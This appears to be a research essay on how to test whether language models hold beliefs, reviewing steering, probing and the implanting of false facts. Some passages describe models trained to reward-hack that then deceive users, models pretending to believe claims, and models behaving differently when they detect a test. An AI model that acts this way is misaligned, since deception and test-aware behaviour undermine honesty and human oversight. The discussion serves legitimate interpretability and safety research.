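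A test less directly related to correctness would be more convincing. If steering towards "correct" made the model believe that Clinton was born in New York City, the model should also name a New York airport when a user wants to fly to her birthplace.

### Competing answers during reasoning

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, use "belief" in a different sense, to mean a representation of a concept that emerges in the activations in response to an input and guides the output. The model need not hold anything to be true. If a prompt states that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital, representations of Paris and New York both count as beliefs, and the final answer counts as an action. They chose this definition to test one proposed indicator of consciousness,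 but they do not claim that passing the test would show that a model is conscious.

They measure how dominant each belief is while the model reasons. They take an activation, insert it in place of "x" in the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model write. If the text mentions Paris, the activation counts as encoding Paris. They repeat this over many tokens and layers, and each answer's score is the share of activations that encode it. If Paris turned up for 60% of the activations and New York for 15%, the difference would be 0.45, which is the typical figure for Gemma 3 27B when the prompt makes no false claim.

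| False answer in the prompt | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Mentioned neutrally ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Attributed to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Attributed to Encyclopaedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |

The false answer gained more from an encyclopaedia than from Reddit, and far more from either than from a neutral mention. To test whether dominance affects the decision, the researchers repeatedly added an activation encoding the unchosen answer during the model's reasoning. This moved the final scores towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer. Chance would be 50%, because any shift towards that answer counted as a success, even if the model still gave the same answer as before.

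Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether models can monitor these states. They showed a model 30 questions, each labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one answer had been in its activations, and then had it label new questions. Accuracy ranged from 42% to 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. Each model predicted its own states better than the other model's. When the researchers inserted an activation for the false answer without changing the question's text, Gemma labelled that answer "high" 47% of the time, up from 17%. The labels therefore depended partly on the internal state. The researchers add that only a mechanistic study could confirm that a separate process monitors this state.

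These results are weaker evidence about belief in the sense of credence in a proposition. "New York" is not a proposition, and someone who thinks "New York is certainly not the capital" also has New York in mind. Averaging over all of the reasoning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A model that had adopted the encyclopaedia's claim for the sake of the conversation would also show high dominance for New York, so the measure fits acceptance at least as well as belief.

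### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can also produce activations that would never occur naturally, and the model may then respond through a part of the network that it does not normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example. A network receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and computes three units, each of which outputs 0 if its sum is negative:

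- unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network assigns an input to a class we can call "true" if the unit activations add up to more than 0, and to "false" otherwise. The average true activation minus the average false one is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and steering adds this vector to the activations of the false inputs.

| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
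|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| True, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| False, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False, case 1, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False, case 2, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering changes the network's output to "true" for both false inputs. In case 1, though, it does so only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the output would think the edit had reproduced the computation the network normally uses for true statements.

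Grant and colleagues found that three common methods, including adding average differences, produced unnatural activations. Such activations can be harmless, for instance when later layers ignore the unnatural part. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers have disagreed about how often edits succeed through a dormant pathway in practice. One remedy is to keep the edited activation within the natural range. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) does this by moving the activation along the curved surface on which natural activations lie.

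If an edit must be unusually large to work, it may not show what the model normally uses. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models scrambled examples of a task, such as English words paired with the wrong Spanish ones, and used steering to restore the correct behaviour. The effective vectors were 26 times as large as the natural difference between correct and scrambled prompts in a Llama model, and 77 times as large in a Qwen model. When the vectors were shrunk to the natural size, they had less than 2% of the effect of copying in the correct activations at every remaining layer. These two cases did not involve truth, and the researchers had chosen settings where steering worked well. Marks and Tegmark's vector is less open to this objection because it equals the average natural difference, although they added it at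 several layers and the shifts could accumulate.

### Changing a state or pushing an answer

Even an edit of natural size may push the model towards a particular word without changing anything it reasons from. Shih and colleagues show how to distinguish this from an edit that does change what the model reasons from. They trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. In a simplified version, the state is a light that is on or off, and each move is either "switch" or "leave". They altered the activation at a written state so that it encoded "off" while the text still read "on". If the model computes from "off", it should answer "on" after "switch" and "off" after "leave". An edit that only pushed the output towards "off" would give "off" both times.

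The models computed from the edited state. In two versions of the real task, the next state followed from the edited one in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. Changing the next move changed the answer accordingly. We would need this kind of evidence to show that a model has a belief about umbrellas, with different questions in place of the moves. But Shih and colleagues had trained these models to write out every state, and ordinary beliefs may be harder to edit.

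In another test, they changed which label stood for which answer in the tasks where they had used steering. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse, so part of it was tied to a particular word. Experiments on truth could use the same test by telling a model to label true statements "FALSE" and false ones "TRUE". Steering it to believe a false statement should then make it answer "FALSE", while merely pushing it towards the word "TRUE" would make it answer "TRUE".

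Ablation can also mislead, because a model may depend on neurons that don't store the facts it is using. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But the selected neurons' values were nearly constant across questions, so replacing them with values from questions about other countries changed nothing. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that these neurons stored facts about particular capitals.

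### Several explanations for one behaviour

Suppose that an edit stays within the normal range and passes all these tests. A different account of the same computation might still fit the results equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined this problem in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, was 1. There is more than one way to compute this:

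| A | B | A or B | A and B | A only | B only | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A network could work out "A or B" and "A and B", then output 1 when only the first is true. It could instead work out "A only" and "B only", then output 1 when either is true. The outputs would be identical, but the network would represent different things in its intermediate steps.

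Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits, or subsets of its neurons and connections, that did the task perfectly with everything else removed. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logical operations. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the intermediate steps of each. Neurons counted as a match if replacing their values with those from another input changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms matched the network, in a total of 159 ways.

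Larger networks had more explanations, while networks that learned several operations at once had fewer. Language models are much larger but also learn far more tasks, so we can't tell from these results how serious the problem is for them. There is some direct evidence, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits did the same job in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that different reasonable choices of analysis led to different circuits, which were not interchangeable.

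Yavuz studied two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the country made the model prefer the intermediate answer (here, "France") to the final one ("Paris") for 28 of 32 questions across three small models. Copying random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preference on their own, so neither can be called the place where the model stores the answer.

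Such redundancy doesn't necessarily count against belief. Two groups of neurons could both carry the information that umbrellas keep people dry, and for a functionalist it would not matter which one the model used. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may also be good enough for practical purposes if it lets researchers predict and control the model.

Rival explanations matter more when they disagree about what a state encodes, such as truth or expert opinion. Two explanations that fit the results of every edit so far may still predict different results for a new one. For example, the coding agent finds that a function returns a single number, although the documentation describes a list. If a state encodes what the agent takes to be true, pushing "the function returns a list" towards truth should make the agent write code for a list. If the state encodes only what the documentation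 states, the same push should not change the code.

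## Implanted false facts examined with behavioural tests and probes

Researchers have to guess what a model has learned before they can test an ordinary belief, but they can avoid this by teaching the model a false claim themselves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in language models, including that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then used behavioural tests and probes on the same claims. They define "belief depth" as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in pretraining, and they measure the fact's generality, robustness and internal representation.

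### Prompting, editing and finetuning

The facts differ in how hard they are to believe. Some describe events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends, so the model has nothing to unlearn.

| Group | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Bakers bake cakes at 450°F |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
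| After the cutoff | 5 | Syrian forces quickly crushed an uprising against Assad in December 2024 |

Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. In the cake world, bakers also use frozen butter and add olive oil and vinegar to the batter. Slocum and colleagues implanted these worlds in three ways, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B.

Prompting does not change the model's weights. For each fact, Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers put the most effective one at the start of the conversation.

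Mechanistic editing changes a few weights directly. The method they used, AlphaEdit, treats a weight matrix W inside one layer as a lookup table. An activation k for the subject ("the best temperature for baking cakes") retrieves an activation v for the answer ("350°F"), so Wk = v. AlphaEdit looks for a change Δ such that

(W + Δ)k = v′ and Δk₀ = 0,

where v′ stands for "450°F" and k₀ for the subject of any fact that should stay as it is. Because each edit links one short phrase to another, the researchers had to break the cake world into many single-sentence claims.

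Synthetic document finetuning works more like pretraining. Another model writes about 40,000 documents, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, as if the false fact were true, and the target model learns to predict their text. The documents are roughly 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents because without them the model tended to mention the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.

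### The cake fact in an indirect estimate

To measure generality, the researchers gave the model tasks that depend on the fact without mentioning it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules in commercial kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. The estimate depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. In one example from Slocum and colleagues, the finetuned model used a temperature of 450°F in its answer.

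Prompted and finetuned models generally used the implanted facts in such tasks, though less often when the facts were egregious. Edited models mostly did not, and giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim did not reliably help. Prompting would look about as good as finetuning if these tasks were the only test.

The scores leave out answers that the judge, another language model, labelled ambiguous. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers clearly fit the false fact, 10 clearly fit the truth and 60 could fit either. The score would be 30 / 40 = 75%, although only 30% of all the answers clearly fit the false fact.

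### Debate and longer reasoning

The robustness tests challenged the model on the same facts. In one, the model was told that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, it had to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact. In a third, Claude argued against the fact for four turns. One possible argument against the cake fact, for example, is that at 450°F the outside of a cake would burn before the middle set.

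Finetuned models kept most of their implanted beliefs under these tests but abandoned some egregious ones. Prompted models often abandoned theirs. When told to answer from first principles, the prompted model correctly said that Kansas voters had defeated the amendment, while the finetuned model repeated that it had passed by 52% to 48%. In the debate about Kansas, the finetuned model defended this result by citing high turnout in rural counties, while the prompted model eventually conceded that its account was "problematic".

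Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting never changed the underlying belief. That may be right, but the collapse doesn't establish it. A model whose only reason to believe something is a set of instructions has a good reason to drop the belief when asked to answer from common sense. The prompted model may have held a weak belief and then given it up.

The debates also test resistance to argument more than resistance to evidence. In the Kansas transcript, Claude attacks the story as implausible but never cites the real result. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, finetuned models gave up their implanted beliefs much more often. This may reflect a general deference to search results, because models with no implanted facts were swayed about as strongly when the search returned the false account.

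To test whether longer reasoning would undo the beliefs, the researchers finetuned Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the facts, including the one about cake. They tried four ways of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. None consistently weakened the beliefs. One transcript mentions that 350°F is common advice, but after nearly 1,000 tokens it still concludes with 450°F. Models changed position partway through their reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may not reward models for questioning their factual beliefs, in which case longer reasoning is a weak test of those beliefs.

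They also checked whether finetuned models were only pretending to believe the implanted facts. A model told to pretend that a fact was true did well on simple questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer could cause real harm, the pretending model dropped the subtle facts and the events before the cutoff much more often than the finetuned model. This is good evidence against simple pretence for those two kinds of fact, but not for egregious facts such as the cake.

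### What a standard probe finds

The researchers next trained a probe on 200 true and false statements about ordinary subjects, such as the claim that a named airline is a company. They applied it to multiple-choice questions about the implanted facts, with each answer filled in. A false fact counted as implanted only if the probe classified the false answer (such as "450°F") as true and the correct answer ("350°F") as false. Random classification would meet this criterion a quarter of the time.

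Both prompted and finetuned facts usually passed the probe, except for the most egregious ones. A researcher who used only this probe would conclude that prompting changes what a model believes, while one who used only the debates would conclude that it does not. The probe may have been detecting acceptance rather than belief. Lampinen and colleagues found similar reversals when they told a model that it was "opposite day".

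### Adversarial probes

A standard probe learns from facts that nobody implanted, so it might miss a difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues therefore trained adversarial probes to look for such a difference. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. Each probe learned to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects and was then tested on the remaining one, so it had to use a direction learned entirely from other subjects.

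The implanted true facts are there because finetuning itself leaves traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines models trained on false facts that include the cake, and finds that the training biases their representations towards the implanted material. Without the true facts, a probe could succeed by labelling everything implanted as false:

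| Statement | Correct label | Label from a probe that only detects implantation |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted falsehood | False | False |
| Implanted truth | True | False |
| Truth learned in pretraining | True | True |

The middle row penalises probes that use this shortcut. When the researchers left out the implanted truths, the probes caught more of the false events from before the cutoff, so probes do seem able to use it.

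Even with the control, the adversarial probes identified most of the finetuned falsehoods. They failed on all the events after the cutoff and on three of the five before it. The four kinds of test therefore lead to different conclusions about the same facts:

| Test | Prompted facts | Edited facts | Finetuned facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect tasks | Mostly pass | Mostly fail | Mostly pass |
| Challenge and debate | Often fail | Mostly fail | Mostly pass, less often if egregious |
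| Standard probe | Mostly pass | Mostly fail | Mostly pass, except the most egregious |
| Adversarial probe | Fail | Fail | Only the most plausible pass |

### Hidden disbelief or implausibility

One explanation for the last row is that the model still represents the cake claim as false while acting as if it were true. Two findings give this some support. The finetuned model that uses an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems can identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it. Slocum and colleagues also broke down an adversarial probe's direction with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into simpler features, many of which people can interpret. Some of the features that counted towards "false" respond to conspiracy theories and to errors in geography and history.

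But other features in the same direction respond to hypothetical scenarios, or to whether something is normal or unusual. The synthetic documents use words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and the probe may be relying on that difference. Slocum and colleagues accept that a separation need not mean disbelief, since someone can find a fact surprising and still believe it.

Plausibility is also closely tied to how well finetuning works. Before implanting a fact, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the false answer on multiple-choice questions. This probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their measures. The facts that the adversarial probe missed were those that conflicted least with what the model had already learned. For events after the training cutoff, finetuning mostly added new information instead of replacing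 an old belief.

The implanted truths do not fully establish whether the probe detects falsehood or just implausibility, because they may be much less surprising than the claim that cakes need 450°F. A better control would use obscure truths that the model initially considers just as unlikely. If the probe labelled those as false too, it would be detecting implausibility. Steering could show whether the property the probe detects, whichever it is, affects the model's answers. It would if shifting the model's representation of the cake claim along the probe's direction made the model estimate bakery budgets from 350°F.

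*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) later looked for disbelief without training a probe on labelled facts. It used a "Jacobian lens", which translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they would tend to produce at the end. The study measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while Qwen3-8B models answered questions. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact, but when a finetuned model processed the false fact it had been trained on, they were no more prominent than for true facts. This is evidence against hidden disbelief, although a model could represent a claim as false without activating any of those words.

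Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by its fact in a special tag, to make the model believe any new fact placed in that tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that used a new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. With the lens, they again found little sign of disbelief, even though the new facts appeared only in the prompt. But the model abandoned these facts more easily when challenged than models finetuned on one fact did.

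### Whether implanted beliefs spread

If a model really comes to believe the cake claim, its credence in related propositions should change by the right amount. Let R be the claim that bakers use 450°F and B the claim that bakery ovens wear out within ten years. Coherence requires

P(B) = P(B | R) · P(R) + P(B | not R) · P(not R).

Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.8 if R is true and 0.3 if R is false. Raising its credence in R from 0.05 to 0.9 should raise its credence in B from 0.325 to 0.75. Its credence that Paris is in France should stay the same.

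How far an implanted belief spreads depends on how varied the training documents are. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents paraphrased a single description. Greater variety hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on the indirect tasks. A model can therefore learn to repeat a claim without adjusting much else. The implanted facts did carry over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

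*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports less encouraging results for models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes shifted on directly related questions, but not on more distant questions or in practical tasks. The results may differ because a baking temperature determines how to set an oven, while a fact about factory farming can be weighed in many ways.

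Implanting a false fact can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various names referred to something real or fictional, and found that models finetuned on one false fact became worse at telling the two apart. A false fact about cakes is no evidence about whether Hogwarts is real, so this kind of spread looks more like damage than inference.

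In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns later. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents to implant the belief that reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task) is compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief in direct questions, related tasks and debates. Next, they taught the model to cheat by using reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests.

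Models that learn to cheat in this way often start to misbehave in other ways, such as deceiving users. A prompt saying that cheating is acceptable during training largely prevented this, but the implanted belief did not. The finetuned models' misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without either the documents or the prompt.

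The documents did shape later learning in a different experiment. A model trained on documents in which reward hackers favour consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results, gave more consequentialist answers after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny infer that synthetic documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one. They used one model and one training environment, and their main target was a value judgement, so the result may not carry over to factual claims such as baking temperatures. But it does show that a model can pass tests of generality and robustness while an older association still governs how it learns.

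### What belief depth assumes

Slocum and colleagues compare implanted facts with what they call genuine knowledge. A close match shows that the model treats 450°F much as it treats facts from pretraining, but doesn't show whether it believes those facts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly argues that checking whether finetuning has implanted a belief is essentially the same problem as checking for any other belief, and that role-play and sensitivity to context remain possible explanations.

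The robustness measure also gives stubborn models higher scores. A model that abandoned the implanted baking temperature of 450°F after hearing a sound argument about burnt crusts would count as having a shallower belief than one that ignored the argument. Researchers could more easily separate firmness from belief if they varied the quality of the argument as well as the pressure.

All three measures test the effects of an implanted fact, whereas functionalists also care about how the model acquired it. Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notices weakened egregious beliefs but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A person who read thousands of articles about methane-absorbing concrete, each with a warning that it was false, would have no reason to believe them.

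## The case for using several methods, and the objections to it

When researchers implanted false facts through a prompt, the facts usually passed a standard probe but often failed in debate, so whether the model seemed to believe them depended on the test. A researcher could respond by comparing the results of several methods, or by deciding which method to trust most. Yamin and colleagues favour using several. Because belief is so hard to define formally, they write, "both toolkits are valuable", by which they mean tests of a model's outputs and methods that read its activations. The full argument has three premises:

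1. Researchers do not agree on what a belief is, and rival definitions count different things as evidence.
2. Every method leaves open some explanations of its results that do not involve belief.
3. These explanations differ between methods, so results that agree exclude more of them.

Someone who has not chosen a definition of belief has a reason to want evidence that would count under several. But the lack of an agreed definition does not by itself justify using several methods, since a committed dispositionalist could run behavioural tests and ignore activations.

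Even a dispositionalist has reason to study a model's internal states, because she cares about what the model would do in every relevant situation and can test only some of them. Suppose a model correctly warns 50 patients that grapefruit can interfere with some statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs). If one internal state produces all 50 warnings, she has better grounds to expect the model to warn the next patient than if it had memorised 50 separate phrases.

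Each kind of evidence can also fill gaps left by another:

| Method | An explanation it leaves open | Evidence that could exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural test | The model keeps up the same pretence in every test | Activations that show no sign of the model rejecting the claim |
| Probe | The activations carry information that the model never uses | Decisions that change when a researcher edits those activations |
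| Mechanistic experiment | The edit only pushes the model towards certain words | Sensible changes in tasks that call for different words |

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods don't go wrong for the same reasons. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model believes a statement. She has two tests. A model with the belief always passes both, and a model without it passes each one 30% of the time. After one pass, the probability of belief is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.77. If the tests fail independently, a model without the belief passes both only 9% of the time, so two passes raise the probability to 0.92. If a model without the belief always passes the second test after passing the first, the second pass adds nothing. If it does so 80% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.81.

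### Measuring one thing in several ways

Psychologists have long faced this problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. They distinguish reliability, which is agreement between very similar measurements, from validity, which requires agreement between very different ones. A model's reported probability is reliable if it stays the same when a researcher rewords the question. If it also matches the model's bets and a probe's output, that is some evidence that it is valid.

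Campbell and Fiske compare using a single method to looking at a distorted room with one eye from a fixed point. Rooms of many shapes would look the same from that point, but a second viewpoint would rule out most of them.

They also require that a measure of one trait differ from measures of other traits. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The ratings probably reflected a general opinion of each child more than the child's courtesy.

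Tests of language models have a similar weakness, because many use settled facts. The MASK benchmark and most probes do, and researchers often derive steering vectors from the same labelled statements. A state that tracked the consensus could therefore make all three methods agree.

A hypothetical experiment shows how to check for this. For each of 200 statements, a researcher measures whether a model takes the statement to be true and whether it thinks most people believe it. She measures each of these in two ways, with a probe and with bets. The model bets on whether the statement is true in the first case, and on the result of an opinion poll in the second.

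| Measurements compared | Correlation with settled facts only | Correlation with misconceptions included |
|---|---|---|
| Truth from bets, truth from probe | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Truth from bets, popular opinion from probe | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Popular opinion from bets, truth from probe | 0.6 | 0.2 |

When the test uses only settled facts, the two measures of truth agree no better with each other than with the measures of popular opinion, so their agreement is weak evidence of belief. Adding misconceptions separates the measures of truth from those of popular opinion. The experiment still could not exclude expert opinion, which neither the bets nor the probe measured. Campbell and Fiske accept that a researcher can show that a measure differs from the rivals she included, but never from every possible rival.

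Labels can also create artificial agreement between a probe and the model's answers. Yamin and colleagues object that probes trained on labels bring in information from outside the model, which makes it hard to interpret the probes' output as the model's own belief. A researcher could avoid this by training the probe to predict the model's answers instead of the facts. But the probe would then agree with the answers because it was trained to, and the researcher would need another test, such as editing the activations, to learn anything new.

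### Looking inside first

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that beliefs should guide behaviour, but doubt that researchers can find stable beliefs in a language model from behaviour alone. In 2024 they wrote that models do not plan over the long term, have no bodies and only output probabilities for tokens, and that it was unclear whether models had preferences. Models also lack the evolutionary and cultural history that helps people interpret one another. But researchers can read and edit every activation in a model, and restart it in exactly the same state.

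The description of behaviour is now out of date. Agents built on language models carry out long tasks in which they search the web, run code and send emails, and one task can involve many decisions that depend on the same belief. Suppose an agent concludes that a program crashes because it mishandles leap years. It opens the file that calculates dates, prints the intermediate values, rewrites one line and runs the program with 29 February as the date. The belief about leap years explains all of these actions. The agent's goal is also much clearer than that of a model answering an isolated question, because the user asked it to fix the crash.

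Ten actions in one task are still weaker evidence than ten independent tests. The agent's first plan stays in its context window, so later steps may simply follow it. The agent may also check dates whenever a program crashes, because that worked in training. To rule out this habit, a researcher could plant evidence of a different fault and see whether the agent looks elsewhere. Formal tests do not yet cover such agents. Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions and leave other kinds of task to future work.

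Some of the advantages that Herrmann and Levinstein list also help behavioural research. Asking people for a probability can influence the choice they make next. Yamin and colleagues avoid this problem by asking a model for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, which works because the model starts each one afresh.

Herrmann and Levinstein give another reason to examine a model's internals, one that would hold even with better behavioural evidence. A model that recommends job applicants might rely on race or gender and justify its choices in some other way, and they cite research showing how easy it is to produce such justifications. A behavioural test can expose this if the researcher changes the applicant's gender and nothing else, but she has to suspect gender first. Access to activations gives her more places to look, but she also has to suspect gender before she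 can train a probe to look for it.

### Studying behaviour first

Friedman and Duede think researchers should start by studying behaviour in many contexts, partly because, in their view, current probes cannot distinguish belief from acceptance or detect a fragmented belief.

Critics also worry that what a probe finds depends on the concept the researcher chooses. In the model trained on Othello moves, probes for "my" and "your" squares gave very different results from probes for black and white squares. A researcher who looks for truth might likewise find something that only resembles it.

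Friedman and Duede take their model from a dispute in neuroscience. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) argue that behavioural work provides understanding, that interventions on the brain test causes, and that the behavioural work should usually come first. They cite the vision scientist David Marr, who said that nobody could understand how a bird flies by studying only its feathers. They also describe a study that applied neuroscience methods to a microprocessor running three video games. The methods could not explain how the chip worked, although engineers already knew.

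Research on mirror neurons offers an even closer parallel to the problem of belief. These neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual do it. Some researchers inferred that the watching monkey understands the other's intention. Krakauer and colleagues object that no independent behavioural test had shown that the monkey understood anything, so the researchers had mistaken an interpretation for a result. Calling a direction in activation space "belief" because it separates true sentences from false ones would be a similar mistake.

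Behaviour can also suggest which internal mechanisms to look for. Some fish sense their surroundings with a weak electric field, and researchers had studied how the fish's brains respond to signals that cover the whole body. Watching the fish hunt showed them that signals from prey cover a much smaller area. When they applied signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

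Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's environment. Researchers can vary the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools and the text already in the context window. Friedman and Duede recommend "severe" tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. In one of their examples, Geng and colleagues asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about such issues, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that this result is useful whether or not the models have beliefs.

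The case against probes is weaker than it looks because it applies to probes used only on isolated sentences. A researcher can also record a probe's output while varying the evidence and the stakes. Suppose a model treats a ladder as stable when a fall would be harmless but asks for an inspection when the climb is high. If the probe's output for "the ladder is stable" stays the same, the model has probably kept its belief and changed what it accepts. The behaviour alone would leave this unclear, since someone who is 95% sure a ladder is stable might still inspect it before a high climb. Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for such a probe would be a research task in itself, but accept that mechanistic work may produce important results.

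Friedman and Duede acknowledge a further problem with behavioural tests, which is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Varying the context helps only if the model fails to detect some of the tests.

It is also hard to say which contexts are natural. *But What Behavior?* (Froemke, 2026) replies to Krakauer and colleagues that adaptable species such as rodents and humans may have no native habitat, and therefore no definable natural behaviour. Froemke suggests measuring objective outcomes, such as whether an animal survives and reproduces. The same difficulty arises with language models because people use them for such varied work. A researcher could follow Froemke's advice by checking whether an agent's code runs, without asking whether programming is more natural for it than conversation.

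Smolin and Wilder make a more modest case for giving behaviour priority. They say behavioural tests can specify precisely what mechanistic researchers should try to explain. Someone studying activations could, for example, search for whatever produces z, the number they infer from a model's responses about a patient's kidneys. This would be especially useful where the model is wrong. If a patient is ill but z is 0.1, a state that produces the model's decisions should indicate that the patient is healthy, while a probe that tracks the truth would indicate illness.

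This division of labour seems more promising than a general rule about which method should lead. Researchers can adopt it without agreeing that z is a belief, and Smolin and Wilder say a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that it is. But a researcher who starts from z will miss anything that does not affect the behaviour she tested, including knowledge the model never expresses.

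### When probes and answers disagree

Early studies found that probes were often slightly more accurate than models' own answers, and some researchers took this as a sign that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined the disagreements in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that are now long outdated. To the question "Is Sting a police officer?", a model might give "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while a probe gives "yes" only a 0.1 chance of being correct. They sorted such cases into three kinds:

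- **Confabulation:** the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- **Deception:** the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is confident and right. Liu and colleagues use this word because others had, and do not claim that the model intends to mislead anyone.
- **Heterogeneity:** the model's answers are better on some questions and the probe is better on others.

The answer about Sting would count as deception, but such cases were rare. Most disagreements occurred when the model or the probe was uncertain. Deception was common in only one of the three datasets, where the probes also made many errors. In the other two, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

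Liu and colleagues then combined the two sources by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. In the Sting example, counting only "yes" and "no", the model's probability for "yes" is 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78. Averaging this with the probe's 0.1, with equal weights, gives 0.44, so the combined answer would be "no". In four of the six combinations of model and dataset, the average was more accurate than either source alone. On science questions, GPT-J's own answers were right 84.1% of the time, the probe's 88.6% and the combined answers 90.5%.

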